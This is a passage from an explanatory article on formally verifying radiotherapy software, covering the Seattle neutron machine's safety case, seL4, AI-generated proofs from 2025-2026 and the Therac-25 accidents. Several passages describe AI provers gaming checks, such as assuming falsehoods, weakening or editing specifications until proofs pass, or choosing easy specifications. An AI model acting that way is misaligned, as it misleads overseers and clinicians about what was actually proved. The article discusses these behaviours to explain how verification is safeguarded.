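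Pernsteiner and colleagues wrote the model in Alloy, a specification language with a tool that searches for counterexamples. The tool checked every sequence of up to ten events, such as a message arriving or a relay opening. The check covered roughly 2²⁸⁰⁰ states and took seconds. The researchers judged ten events enough for all known treatment scenarios, but the check does not rule out failures in longer sequences.

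To guard against a vacuous proof, they also had the tool produce three kinds of run within the same bound. In one, the settings stay within tolerance and the beam stays on. In another, a setting drifts but the operator has given the override. In the third, a setting drifts without an override and the beam goes off.

Alloy produced a run in which the network lost a message and the machine violated prescription safety. The team had to add an assumption it had left out, that the Ethernet network does not drop messages. Prescription safety in the new system therefore depended on messages arriving, whereas Jacky and colleagues had written in 2001 that safety in the previous control system never did.

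### Which links are proved and which are vouched for

A model like this can show that the conclusion follows from the properties of the components, but someone still has to show that the real components have those properties. The team labeled each property with the name of a tool that would supply the evidence. Their safety case checker runs these tools, records whether each one succeeded, and passes the results to Alloy.

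| Component | What has to hold | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy control program | It signals a shutdown whenever it receives an out-of-tolerance reading | Solver-based proof |
| Connections inside that program | Each one leads to a part of the program that exists | Automatic check |
| Connection from the program to the logic controller | The shutdown signal reaches the right relay | Automatic analysis |
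| Logic controller | Nothing else changes that relay, and opening it cuts the power to the coil | Automatic analysis |
| Embedded controllers, hard-wired relays, Ethernet network, physical parts | They behave as the model assumes | Expert approval and review of documents |

The first row contains the strongest result. The verifier makes the same kind of one-step check as in the dose-cap example. The check starts from an arbitrary state of the control program and an arbitrary incoming event, so it is not limited to ten events. It needs no hand-written loop invariants because the Seattle programmers avoided the EPICS features that would have made their program hard to analyse.

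The last row contains the weakest evidence. The original vendor had supplied the embedded controllers, and the hospital's engineers treated them as black boxes. The only description of the hard-wired relays was a circuit diagram that no tool could read. For each of these properties, an expert explained in writing what they had inspected and why it was convincing, with a name and a date. In the Alloy model, the statement that the controllers are correct points to a file of these inspections, and a simple text tool confirms that the entry is there.

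The checker counts a solver's proof and a signed note equally as successes. Pernsteiner and colleagues leave human auditors to judge whether the evidence is good enough. The phrase "machine-checked safety case" can therefore suggest more checking than was done. A computer checked the logic that joins the parts, and it proved or analysed the parts that the hospital's own engineers modify. For the hardware at both ends of the chain, where the sensors take their readings and the relays cut the power, it confirmed only that an expert had signed.

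The model and the tools came to only 2,700 lines of code. Of these, 441 were specific to the solver-based verifier, which also relied on large existing tools such as the Z3 solver. A complete check ran in under an hour on a laptop, so the staff can repeat it after each change to the software. They could hardly have done that if they had to check 105 steps by eye.

### The faults that came to light

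The most serious fault was in the check of the gantry angle. The sensor reads from −0.5 to 360.5 degrees, so the same position can read as 0 or 360, and the program was supposed to treat these readings as equal. It accepted a measured angle if either that angle or 360 minus that angle matched the prescribed angle. This works when the prescribed angle is 0 and the reading is 360. But the program also accepted a reading of 200 for a prescribed angle of 160, because 360 − 200 = 160, even though the gantry was 40 degrees out of place.

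The second condition passes a test of the case it was written for. It fails for nearly every other angle, but only when the gantry is at the mirror image of its prescribed position, which a tester has little reason to try. The solver searches for any pair of angles that breaks the rule, and it found a prescription of 312 degrees with a reading of 48.

The hospital's engineers found this fault before the verifier did, early in the first production run of the new software. They told the computer scientists only that the code had a bug involving the gantry angle. The verifier then produced a counterexample without further hints, and the check succeeded once the engineers had corrected the code. This was a fair test of the tool, although the hint partly informed it. Reviews and tests before that run had missed the fault, which suggests that using the verifier earlier would have caught it sooner.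 The fault could have harmed a patient only if the therapist, who sets the gantry by hand and eye, had made a mistake at the same time.

Verification also revealed that the control program relied on undocumented behavior in a library operation that keeps the part of a list between two positions. According to the documentation, the result includes both end positions, but the installed version left out the last one, and the program gave correct results only when it did. Because the computer scientists had built their verifier from the documentation, it reported that the program could send a wrong signal to the logic controller, which might leave the beam on with a setting out of tolerance.

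This could not happen on the machine as installed, but it could have happened after a routine upgrade of the library, a danger the engineers had not known about. They changed the program when they later installed the newer version. The episode ended well because the mismatch produced a false alarm about the current machine. If the program had been correct only under the documented behavior, the same mismatch would have produced a valid proof about a library the machine did not have.

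The simplest tool looked for connections inside the program that led nowhere and found 59. Three, caused by a misspelled name, were serious because they would have kept the operator from learning of certain error conditions. Another three were harmless leftovers from deleted code. The other 53 pointed to parts of a separate EPICS installation on the network, and the programmers should have marked them as external.

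The team also found a mistake in its own argument. Its first model included a relay in the logic controller that combined the signals for the gantry and the couch. When the team had to give the relay's number so that a tool could examine it, they found that the relay did not exist and that the control program combined the signals itself. The mistake came to light because the team required concrete evidence for each claim. A consistency check might have missed it, since a model can be consistent even if the machine it describes does not exist.

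### Checking the language underneath

The proof about the control program assumes that EPICS runs the program as the verifier expects. Jacky, Banerian and colleagues examined this assumption in *Automatic Formal Verification for EPICS* (2017). The control program consists of over 1,700 "records", small units that each read, calculate or send a value, but it uses just 19 types. The team used the proof assistant Coq to write a mathematical definition of what these types do, based on the EPICS reference manual. They then built a tool that checks the log of a real run against this definition, and proved that the tool never accepts a run that the definition forbids.

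They used this tool to compare the definition with the real EPICS software on more than 20 million randomly generated programs, and found dozens of discrepancies. Most came from their own misreading of the manual or the code, and the others from gaps and ambiguities in the manual. For example, the manual did not give the starting value of one option, and the team had guessed wrong. None of the discrepancies affected the therapy program.

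This is substantial evidence about EPICS, but it comes from testing rather than proof, and each random program had only five records. It supports the gantry proof only indirectly, because the verifier that produced that proof does not use the Coq definition. The verifier contains a separate imitation of EPICS, which the team had tested but not proved correct. When the team planted errors in programs to check whether the verifier would report them, they also found a few errors in the verifier itself.

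People can also get the properties wrong. According to slides by Jacky and colleagues, the overall requirement breaks down into hundreds of detailed ones, and someone has to write each with the right conditions. The gantry property, for example, applies only when the prescribed and measured angles differ by more than one degree, the operator has not overridden the check, and the machine is not in experiment mode. When the team left out a condition, the verifier reported normal behavior as a fault, which was easy to notice. When they added a condition that was too strong, the verifier could miss planted errors and report no faults.

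The team hoped to remove much of this uncertainty with a verified compiler. It would turn an EPICS program into a stand-alone program that provably does the same thing, so most of the EPICS software would no longer be needed. *Practical Verification of Safety-Critical Systems* (Pernsteiner, 2018) describes a first version, which handled a fragment of the EPICS language and compiled portions of the therapy program. It was still some way from replacing EPICS in the clinic.

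### The machine since then

The Seattle machine has treated more than 3,500 patients since 1984 and is still in use. Lehnert calls it the last facility in the world that treats patients with fast neutrons, though the University of Washington's *UW Medical Cyclotron Facility* reports that there are two. In October 2022 the clinic introduced intensity-modulated treatment, which spares more of the healthy tissue around a tumour, and 90 to 95% of its patients now receive it.

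The new treatment required upgrades to the leaves, the control system and the planning software. Lehnert lists these upgrades but does not mention the safety case. The 2016 results apply to code changed since then only if somebody has rerun the checks, and to a new treatment method only if somebody has confirmed that the model and its ten events still cover it.

Lehnert describes a physical check of individual treatment plans. Staff measure the dose at one point with an ionisation chamber. They also irradiate a plastic plate with the planned beam, which makes some of the carbon in it radioactive, then scan the plate and compare the pattern with a computer simulation. This tests the output of the whole chain, including the hardware that the safety case had to assume was working correctly, but only for that plan on that day.

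### Proton therapy in Boston and radiation monitors at CERN

Researchers had worked on a proton therapy machine in Boston before the Seattle safety case. A 2003 study traced the machine's emergency shutdown through the software and recorded each module's assumptions about the others. A 2011 study addressed a different property, that the system should insert a physical beam stop to end irradiation if someone inadvertently opens the treatment room door during treatment. The researchers built an argument for this property from the whole system down to the code, using an analysis tool made for the purpose.

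According to Pernsteiner and colleagues, the Boston tool's analysis was interactive rather than fully automatic, and it produced a list of obligations, meaning facts about the software that somebody would have to find evidence for. It produced no obligations for the other components and did not link the overall argument to the evidence. The Boston study thus showed what would have to be true for the door to stop the beam, and the Seattle team went on to prove some of the corresponding facts about its own machine.

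The verification closest to dose itself comes from CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, whose radiation monitors raise an alarm when the measured dose is too high. Engineers there proved exhaustively that the monitors generate this alarm as specified. During this work, a formal tool took one second to find a fault that would have appeared only after seven years of running. Formal tools can do this because they can skip the intervening steps, as the solver did with the 8-bit counter.

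A radiation monitor is simpler to verify than a therapy machine because it converts a measurement into a dose and compares the dose with a limit, using quantities that are all inside the device. The proof still assumes that the detector's measurement is correct. The alarm also doesn't stop the radiation, so protection depends on what people or other equipment do when it sounds.

### Where dose enters the Seattle requirement

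None of these results proves that a machine keeps a patient's dose below a limit. The Seattle proof is about machine settings, and the Boston study is about a door and a beam stop. CERN's proof is about a measured dose, but the device it covers warns people rather than treating them.

The Seattle engineers' main safety requirement includes dose. Jacky's *EPICS-Based Control System for a Radiation Therapy Machine* states that the beam may turn on or stay on only when all settings match the prescription and both the daily and total doses are below their prescribed values. The prescription safety property that Pernsteiner and colleagues proved covers only the settings, not the dose.

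The dose monitor hardware still ends each treatment at the prescribed dose, without using software. According to Jacky, the dose rate is so low that the patient receives a negligible dose after the command to stop, so the stopping delay matters much less than it would with a FLASH beam. This sensible design explains why a team that wanted to verify software concentrated on the settings.

The software still has to supply the right dose value. Ernst, Grossman and colleagues point out in *Toward a Dependability Case Language and Workflow for a Radiation Therapy System* that a patient could receive too much radiation if the software loads a prescription incorrectly. If it loaded 11.5 Gy instead of 1.15 Gy, the gantry, couch and leaves could all be within tolerance, so prescription safety would hold. The hardware, working correctly, would then stop the beam at ten times the intended dose. The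 program also reads values back from the controllers and compares them with the prescription, which might catch a loading error but would not catch one made earlier, when the program fetched the prescription from the database.

The evidence for that earlier step comes from a test. Jacky retrieved different sets of prescribed settings from the database ten thousand times in about half an hour, compared each one with the original, and found no errors. If retrievals fail independently and with a constant probability, the failure rate is below about three in ten thousand, with 95% confidence. Jacky was also considering storing a checksum with each prescription. This is a short number calculated from the whole prescription, which the control computer could recalculate before treatment began to detect a corrupted copy.

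## What restrictions make such proofs possible, and can AI-written proofs relax them?

The Seattle verifier worked on one control program. No tool can correctly determine, for every control program, whether the program obeys a dose cap. The mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951 that the same is true of nearly every question about what programs do. An engineer can still design a particular program so that a proof about it is possible, but must accept several restrictions to do so.

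### Why no tool can check every program

Rice's theorem shows that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has a given nontrivial behavioral property. A property is behavioral if it depends on what the program does rather than on its text, such as whether the program ever delivers more than 2.20 Gy. A behavioral property is nontrivial if some programs have it and others don't.

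No algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it obeys a dose cap. This follows from Alan Turing's proof that no algorithm can determine for every program whether it eventually halts. Suppose a perfect cap checker existed. To find out whether some program A halts, someone could write a new program that first runs A, without access to the beam, and then delivers 10 Gy. If A halts, the new program breaks the cap. If A runs forever, the beam never comes on and the cap holds. Anyone could therefore tell from the checker's result whether A halts, and this would work for every A, which Turing proved impossible.

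The argument fails if the checker may reject some programs or return "unknown", as solvers do. A tool can also require the programmer to supply part of the proof, such as an invariant, and only check it. If a program has finitely many states, a tool can in principle try them all. The program in the argument also would not be used in a clinic, because an engineer who noticed that the dose depended on whether an unrelated calculation ever finished would rewrite it.

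### Restrictions that let a proof succeed

The property has to concern quantities that the program can read or control, but Kang and Jackson point out in *Dependability Arguments with Trusted Bases* that customers mostly care about things outside the program. Their example is software that copies a file from one computer to another. The customer wants the two files to match, a requirement that does not mention the software. Engineers have to find a specification for the software that, together with assumptions about the disks and the network, implies that the files match.

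In the dose-cap example, the 2% limit on the sensor's error links the program's sensor reading to the true dose, which the program does not have. If the engineer deleted that line from the constraints, any reading would be compatible with any dose, and the solver would return a counterexample at once.

Programs are also much easier to prove correct if they have finite state and bounded running time. The best-known example is seL4, an operating-system kernel, the part of the system with unlimited access to the hardware. *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) describes how the team designed the kernel for proof and then proved that its C code does only what an abstract specification allows. The specification uses finite machine words, such as 32-bit integers, so it could not have hidden an overflow like that of the 8-bit dose counter. The team also proved that every call to the kernel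 finishes.

Almost all of the kernel's operations take a short, bounded time. The exception is deleting an object, where the clean-up can go on indefinitely, so the designers made deletion interruptible and had the kernel record its progress. A dose controller needs such bounds even more, because its proof depends on a 10-millisecond interval between readings, which would not hold if one pass through the controller's loop could take arbitrarily long.

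Interrupts also make proofs harder. If other code may run between steps A and B of a program, A has to leave the system in a state where any of that code can run correctly, and that code has to do the same for B. The seL4 team kept interrupts off most of the time, checked for them only at a few chosen points, and limited the proof to a single processor. They say proofs about concurrent programs are much harder than proofs about sequential ones.

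The programmers also restricted their language, writing the kernel in a large subset of C that excludes, among other things, jumps to arbitrary labels and calls through function pointers, where the source code does not show which function will run. The restriction with the widest effect forbids taking the memory address of a local variable. The proof tools assume that local variables are separate from the rest of memory. If code could pass their addresses around, a write elsewhere in the kernel might change them, and a proof about one function would have to consider all the others. The Seattle programmers avoided certain EPICS features for the same reason.

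Finally, the trusted base has to be small, and other code must be unable to interfere with it. In Kang and Jackson's version of the idea, the base must secure the requirement regardless of how everything else behaves. They write OK for the set of all components and requirements that are as they should be, and TB(r) for the trusted base of a requirement r. The argument for each requirement is then

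TB(r) ⊆ OK ⇒ r ∈ OK.

This means that the requirement holds if every component in the base works. The traditional argument assumes that *all* components work, which is easier to state but much harder to support with evidence.

In the simplest design for copying a file, the base contains everything: both disks, both programs and the network. Kang and Jackson then consider a design in which the sending program also transmits a hash, a kind of checksum for the whole file. The receiving program writes the file to disk, reads it back, recalculates the hash and compares it with the one it received. If the network damages the file, the hashes don't match, so the base no longer includes the network. However, this design ensures only that a failed transfer is noticed, which is a weaker requirement than ensuring that the file arrives.

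They had expected the two programs to be sufficient, but when they analysed a model of the design, they found that the requirement also depended on the sender's disk. If the disk returns the wrong data, the program correctly calculates a hash of that wrong data. Claims about what belongs in the trusted base therefore need checking too.

Kang and Jackson's later paper, *Patterns for Building Dependable Systems with Trusted Bases*, describes this end-to-end check as one of two patterns. The other is a trusted kernel, a small core that guards some resource, much as a dose controller guards the relays. Jackson (2010) cites the Therac-25 as an example of the opposite design, in which a bug anywhere in the software could undermine the entire system.

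An operating-system kernel like seL4 can provide the isolation. Its proof holds whatever user programs do, even if they attack the kernel. If a dose controller and a display for patient records ran on it with their memory kept apart, the display could misbehave without altering the dose count. But code moved out of the kernel can remain in the trusted base. Klein and colleagues left memory allocation decisions to a program outside the kernel, and they note that this program must still work correctly, although engineers can verify it separately.

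### Restrictions that make a finished proof useful

A solver does not check whether its assumptions are true, so a proof can succeed without protecting anyone. Assumptions about the environment need limits that somebody has established, such as the 50-millisecond stopping time. Klein and colleagues assumed that the compiler, assembly code, start-up code, cache management and hardware were all correct. They kept their assumptions as weak as possible where they could. For example, they assumed only that an instruction that reads the cause of a memory fault leaves the program's memory unchanged, which is easy to check. A dose cap needs stronger assumptions because they must include numbers for the physical world.

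The proof also needs a check against vacuity, where a program satisfies the specification without doing anything useful. The seL4 team proved that the code follows a full description of the kernel, which rules out a kernel that ignores requests. Their abstract specification still has a gap of this kind, because it lets the scheduler, which decides what runs next, pick any ready program or leave the processor idle. A scheduler that always left the processor idle would satisfy it. The team closed the gap in a second, more detailed specification, which requires the scheduler to give programs turns by priority.

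The proof also has to be redone after every change, or it no longer describes the current system. The seL4 team recorded how much work this took.

| Change to the kernel | Effort to prove it again |
|---|---|
| Small local optimisations | Low, roughly in proportion to their size |
| A new call that combines existing ones | Less than one person-week |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces, which changed 12% of the prototype's code and added another 37% | 1.5 to 2 person-years |
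| Reply capabilities, which affected less than 5% of the code | About 1 person-year, or 17% of the original proof effort |

The last row shows that the size of a change does not reliably predict how much proof work it requires. A reply capability is a permission to answer one message. The kernel creates this permission on the spot and deletes it after use. The existing proof relied on strict conditions for creating and deleting permissions, and the new feature broke several invariants that other parts of the proof used.

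### What the labor cost for seL4

The kernel has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. Proving it correct took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, which people wrote and a computer checked. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel, the proof covers 7,500 lines of the C code and leaves out the start-up code. About nine of the 20 person-years went into tools and libraries that other projects can reuse. The team estimated that proving a second kernel of the same kind correct would take six person-years.

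Everything else took much less effort. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years, and the abstract specification took four person-months. Most of the proof effort went into invariants. The team needed more than 150, and they accounted for 80% of the work in the first and larger stage of the proof. The dose cap needed only one additional term, 0.001k, to become an invariant, but finding that term took some thought.

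Students using the kernel and engineers porting it to another processor had found 16 defects in the code before verification began in earnest, and verification found another 144. Many were simple mistakes such as typing errors.

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, puts the effort at 23 lines of proof and half a person-day for every line of code. At that rate, a proof of the 15,786 lines of C that ran the Seattle machine from 1999 would have taken about 36 person-years. Kleppmann argues that for most systems the bugs are expected to cost less than the proof, and he guesses that only a few hundred people in the world can write such proofs.

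He also predicted, in December 2025, that AI would make formal verification cheap enough for ordinary software. Language models often produce convincing nonsense, but here it does little damage because a proof checker rejects any invalid step and the model can try again. People therefore don't have to trust the model or read its proof. In Lean, a programming language that is also a proof assistant, a small piece of code called the kernel, which is unrelated to an operating system's kernel, does the checking. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and that a bug in one is unlikely to be present in another.

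### What language models could prove in 2025

*A benchmark for vericoding* tested how much of the labor models could take over. It defines vericoding as generating formally verified code from a formal specification. The benchmark contains 12,504 specifications, of which 10,868 passed the quality checks. In a typical task, the model receives the specification of a single function and must write both the function and the proof.

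A script first rejects attempts that use known tricks, such as telling the verifier to assume something false, which would let it prove anything, or rewriting the specification so that any program satisfies it. The verifier then checks the remaining attempts. If it reports errors, they are returned to the model, which tries again, usually up to a total of five attempts.

| Language | Tasks solved by at least one of nine models | Tasks solved by the best single model |
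|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82% | 68% |
| Verus (a verifier for the language Rust) | 44% | 31% |
| Lean | 27% | 18% |

The gap between Dafny and Verus matters for control software because the models did best in Dafny, where a bug like the one in the 8-bit dose counter would not show up. Dafny's numbers are the ordinary whole numbers of mathematics, whereas a proof in Verus has to deal with machine numbers that can overflow. The researchers think this is one reason for the lower scores in Verus. On tasks about arithmetic with very large numbers, the nine models together solved 48% in Dafny and 5% in Verus.

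These problems were also small, usually solvable in under 100 lines of code, and longer solutions were more likely to fail. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) similarly criticizes Coq benchmarks for consisting almost entirely of sequential programs and leaving out concurrency and shared memory. The seL4 designers tried to keep both of these features out of their proof.

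A benchmark that supplies a finished theorem also leaves out the work of choosing definitions. In Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, one Lean user reports that his worst frustrations seldom came from proving a single theorem. More often, he discovered that an earlier choice of definitions was wrong and had to rewrite much of what he had built on it.

The scores still rose quickly. On 782 older Dafny tasks, in which the program is provided and only has to be verified, the best result went from 68% in June 2024 to 89% for a single model in 2025. Progress in Lean was faster. The vericoding benchmark includes 161 tasks from an earlier collection called CLEVER, and the nine models together solved only 8% of them. *VeriBench* (2026) reports that Sosso and colleagues found that same year that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, nearly saturates CLEVER when it receives feedback from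 the compiler. The two tests had different set-ups, so the change in models accounts for only part of the difference.

### What AI proved about real software in 2026

In 2026, it became feasible for AI to write proofs for whole pieces of software. In February, *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) described how Claude Code developed the correctness proof for one stage of a compiler. The researchers gave high-level guidance, reviewed the results, and occasionally explained reasoning in ordinary language, but wrote none of the formal proof.

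The seL4 proofs were harder for the models. In March, *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) used a theorem from that project to show why existing models struggle with real systems. The human proofs draw on lemmas and proof commands that developers had prepared for software verification. To address this, the researchers combine a specially trained model, which proposes proof steps, with fixed rules that repair errors in them.

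In June, slides from Lean (2026) reported that a general-purpose AI had translated zlib, a widely used C library for compressing data, into Lean without human help. The translation passed the library's tests, and the AI proved it correct. The theorem on the slide states that decompressing compressed data returns the original, provided the data fit within a set size.

This theorem is useful, but weaker than "correct" suggests. A compressor and decompressor that merely copied their input would satisfy it. The theorem also covers only files that the compressor produced, so it does not apply to a damaged or malicious file from elsewhere. Only the tests give evidence that the translation does what zlib does.

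The most ambitious result came in November. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*, announced that AI agents at Google DeepMind had verified the core cryptographic protections of Signal, the messaging app, down to machine instructions. Their announcement puts the proof at over three million lines of Lean, and press reports at about 6.5 million. According to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), the verification took four weeks. This is calendar time for a team with many agents, so one cannot simply compare it with the 20 person-years for seL4. (Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* gives the seL4 figure as twenty years, which confuses the two measures.)

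The proof covers less than the headlines imply. The team verified a small program built around Signal's library for conversations between two people, not the whole library, as EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) points out. Libnanews' *Signal* adds that the proof takes the behavior of the low-level cryptographic components as given. The proof also depends on about 26,000 lines of specification and machine description being correct. By comparison, the abstract specification of seL4 was 4,900 lines long. The two figures count different things, but there is no sign in them that making proofs easier to produce leaves people with less to read.

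To guard against empty results, the team put two previously fixed bugs back into a copy of the code, and in both cases the system proved that the faulty version was insecure. An engineer could do the same for a dose cap by restoring the 8-bit counter and confirming that the proof fails. Such a test shows that the specification excludes the planted faults, but it cannot reveal a requirement that everyone forgot.

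### When proofs are cheap, specifications become the bottleneck

Kleppmann expects the difficulty to move from the proof to the specification, where people will have to make sure that the proved properties are the ones they care about. He considers this progress, since writing a specification is far quicker than writing a proof. He also thinks that AI can help by translating between formal and ordinary language, and that the risk of losing subtleties in translation is manageable.

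The Signal project supports the first part of his prediction. Tom's Hardware quotes the researchers as saying "the majority of our effort went not into proofs but into specifications". Human experts reviewed every specification, but the agents flagged only about 1% of the codebase for a person to review.

The evidence gives less support to his confidence about translation. When the vericoding researchers inspected a random sample of the benchmark tasks that models had solved, they found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations. So in roughly one case in four, the proof was valid but established something other than what the original task's author had intended. Language models had produced many of the bad translations, which had then passed a check by another language model. VeriBench reports that Sosso and colleagues also found bugs in benchmark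 specifications.

Such errors can be very small. Suppose a clinic asks for software that keeps the dose at or below 2.20 Gy, and a model formalises this as "the *reading* never exceeds 2.20 Gy". The statement looks right, and a proof of it would be valid, but the dose could still exceed the limit. If the sensor reads 2% low, a reading of 2.20 Gy corresponds to a true dose of about 2.24 Gy.

The history of seL4 suggests that specifications take more work than they first appear to. The abstract specification took four person-months to write, but the first stage of the proof then led to some 300 changes in it and 200 in the more detailed one. About half of these changes concerned bugs in the design or its algorithms, so the people working on the proof were also finding out what the specification should have been. An AI agent can pass on the same discoveries if it reports that a statement is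 false. But if it may edit the statement until the proof succeeds, nobody learns of the error, so the vericoding researchers blocked changes to the specification.

Sometimes a specification takes little work to write because the software has to match something that already exists. A compiler, for example, must preserve the meaning of the program it translates. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* describes a similar case, the translation of 1,276 statements from a textbook on formal proof into Lean. AI models produced verified translations of 97% of them. People solved six very hard ones in about two days, and the models then finished the rest. The company estimates that the whole job would have taken people two and three-quarter years of work. Its software generated the specifications automatically, since a correct translation was one equivalent to the original. A dose cap has no original to match, so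 someone has to decide that the limit is 2.20 Gy, that it applies to one session, and that it concerns the true dose.

Some projects leave even these decisions to AI. In *Lean Squad*, Syme (2026) describes agents that study existing software, write specifications for it and prove theorems, with almost no human labor. On three real codebases, they proved over 1,200 theorems and found real bugs in a drone's autopilot. The bugs are good evidence that the method is useful, but the number of theorems is weaker evidence because an agent that chooses its own specifications can choose easy ones. This hardly matters for finding bugs, since any true discovery helps, but it matters a great deal for claiming that a machine is safe, because one missing requirement can be enough to injure someone. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, notes that designers cannot anticipate everything that will go wrong once people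 start using an application.

### Which restrictions are a matter of labor

Programmers restrict the language largely to reduce the work of writing proofs. The seL4 team avoided awkward features because people would have had to write the extra proofs. The Signal proof is about compiled machine instructions, so it does not depend on the compiler, and the programmers did not have to write in a special subset of the language for it. If machines write the proofs, programmers can keep more of their usual habits, although concurrent programs are still harder to verify.

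Redoing a proof after a change also takes labor, and the work is sometimes thankless. *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* (Ochem, 2026), by the chief product officer of AdaCore, a company that sells verification tools, describes code that he had proved correct seven years earlier. The code had not changed, but a newer version of the prover could no longer complete the proof. Repairing it would have taken him several days, so he gave the job to an AI agent, which he found particularly effective. This was an easy case because the code already contained much of the reasoning behind the old proof. When the machine itself changes, somebody also has to check whether the specification still fits it, as with the new treatment method in Seattle.

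If proofs take little work to produce, a larger trusted base becomes practical to the extent that it consists of software. Engineers can then verify the dose controller together with the program that loads the prescription. The sensors and relays stay in the base however good the provers become. Engineers would still have good reason to keep the base small, because every additional component brings more specifications for people to review.

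Programs are restricted to bounded running time partly because bounds are hard to find, and an AI prover may find some that people would miss. But the beam keeps delivering dose while the software calculates, so the program has to meet its deadline no matter who writes the proof. AI also can't get around Rice's theorem, because a language model running on a computer is an algorithm, and no algorithm can decide for every program whether that program obeys the dose cap.

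Checking that a proof is not vacuous takes little effort, and AI can propose other checks, such as planting faults that the proof should catch. But the code does not contain the information needed to judge whether a specification captures what the clinic needs, or which property to prove. If no known relation connects the program's readings to the harm people want to prevent, a faster prover will not help.

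Assumptions about the environment are the clearest limit on what AI-written proofs can relax. AI might find a proof that needs weaker assumptions, or identify an assumption that engineers had overlooked. But whether a relay always opens within 50 milliseconds is a physical fact that someone has to measure.

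## How can a machine with proved software still harm a patient?

None of the machines in the best-known radiotherapy accidents ran formally verified software. But investigators reconstructed most of these accidents in enough detail that a reader can infer from their reports which property, if proved, would have kept the beam off, and whether a dose cap alone would have been enough. The investigators themselves were looking for causes and did not consider proofs.

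### Therac-25: two coding errors and a dose reading near zero

The Therac-25 was an accelerator that treated patients with either electrons or X-rays. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave massive overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada, and three of them died as a result. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits and government files. The doses are rough estimates, partly because the number of pulses before shutdown varied greatly between machines.

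| Place and date | Prescribed dose, where known | Estimated dose |
|---|---|---|
| Marietta, Georgia, June 1985 | – | One or two doses of 150–200 Gy |
| Hamilton, Ontario, July 1985 | – | 130–170 Gy |
| Yakima, Washington, December 1985 | – | Unknown, but much lower than in 1987 |
| Tyler, Texas, March 1986 | 1.8 Gy | 165–250 Gy |
| Tyler, Texas, April 1986 | – | Over 40 Gy (hospital) or 250 Gy (manufacturer) |
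| Yakima, Washington, January 1987 | 0.86 Gy | 80–100 Gy |

A turntable in the machine's head moved the right equipment into the beam: magnets that spread the beam for electrons, or a metal target and a cone-shaped filter for X-rays. The target and filter absorbed so much energy that X-rays needed about 100 times the beam current used for electrons. If the machine ran at X-ray current with the turntable in another position, a concentrated beam hit the patient.

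In both Tyler accidents, the operator typed "x" for X-ray out of habit, moved the cursor up, changed the entry to "e" for electron, and returned to the bottom of the screen within eight seconds. The software ran several tasks at once, and they shared variables without proper synchronisation. One task had already read the "x" and looked up the beam settings for X-rays. It then took about eight seconds to set the bending magnets, but it checked for edits only at the start of that time because it cleared a flag too early. Meanwhile, another task read the corrected entry and moved the turntable to the electron position, and the screen showed "beam ready".

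The second Yakima accident had a different cause. The program checked the turntable's position only when a one-byte variable was not 0. A set-up routine, which ran several hundred times before a treatment, added 1 to the variable on each pass instead of setting it to 1. On every 256th pass the variable rolled over to 0 and the program skipped the check. The operator pressed the "set" button during one of these passes, and the beam came on with the turntable in a position meant only for lining up the patient with a light.

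One property would have ruled out both errors: whenever the beam is on, the turntable's position fits the beam settings. The machine had the information to check this, since it stored the settings and read the position from three switches. A model checker could find the first error without anyone having to type quickly. The Tyler physicist needed practice before he could reproduce that error, and the manufacturer's engineers at first could not. A solver could find the second error the same way it found the rollover of the 8-bit dose counter. The proof would still assume that the switches work, and after the Hamilton accident the manufacturer found that a single broken connection could give the computer an ambiguous reading of the turntable's position.

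A proved dose cap would not have been enough. In the first Tyler accident, the machine displayed 6 monitor units out of the 202 requested because the radiation had saturated the ionisation chambers. With a proved cap of 300 units, the count would still have stayed far below the cap while the patient received a fatal dose. At Yakima in 1987, there was no chamber in the beam because nobody expected a beam with the turntable in that position.

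Even with an accurate sensor, the machine would have stopped the beam too late. The first Tyler patient received at least 165 Gy in less than a second, according to later simulations. At that rate, about 10 Gy would reach the patient during the 60-millisecond delay in the earlier worked example, more than four times the 2.20 Gy cap.

The manufacturer eventually added a circuit that stops the beam, without relying on software, after a single pulse above a fixed threshold. The software had waited for three high readings in a row, which took about 300 milliseconds. The new circuit still needs a chamber in the beam, so the manufacturer also added an independent sensor and a hardware interlock for the turntable.

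Another useful property, easy to state and prove, is that a dose fault always requires a full reset. After many kinds of fault, the operator could resume treatment with one key, up to five times. Operators did so routinely because some clinics saw dozens of harmless faults a day. Canadian regulators asked the manufacturer to make dose-rate faults end the treatment, but the manufacturer only cut the retries from five to three. Requiring a full reset would have limited the harm but not prevented it. The Yakima patient received an estimated 40 to 50 Gy in each of two attempts, so the rule would have halved the dose and still left a very serious injury.

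### The same bug on a machine with interlocks

The data-entry bug that killed two Therac-25 patients was also present in an earlier model, the Therac-20, but that machine had independent circuits that kept the beam off when the settings were wrong. A physicist at the University of Chicago noticed that fuses blew and breakers tripped on his Therac-20 as often as three times a week whenever a new class of students started using it. He traced the failures to the bug, which the students triggered by editing prescriptions in unusual ways.

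This comparison is unusually direct evidence for keeping the trusted base small. The Therac-20's data-entry software was outside the trusted base for this hazard, so it could fail without hurting anyone. The manufacturer replaced many of the hardware interlocks with software checks in the Therac-25.

The manufacturer had also done a safety analysis, which put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹. The manufacturer assumed that testing had dealt with programming errors and left any remaining ones out of the analysis. After the Hamilton accident, it suspected a faulty switch but could not reproduce the fault. It still claimed that its changes improved safety by at least five orders of magnitude. Staff at Yakima later wrote that this figure was one reason they did not believe the machine had injured their first patient. A proof could mislead hospital staff in the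 same way if they hear that the software is "proved safe" but not what the proof assumes.

### Panama: a correct machine with the wrong treatment time

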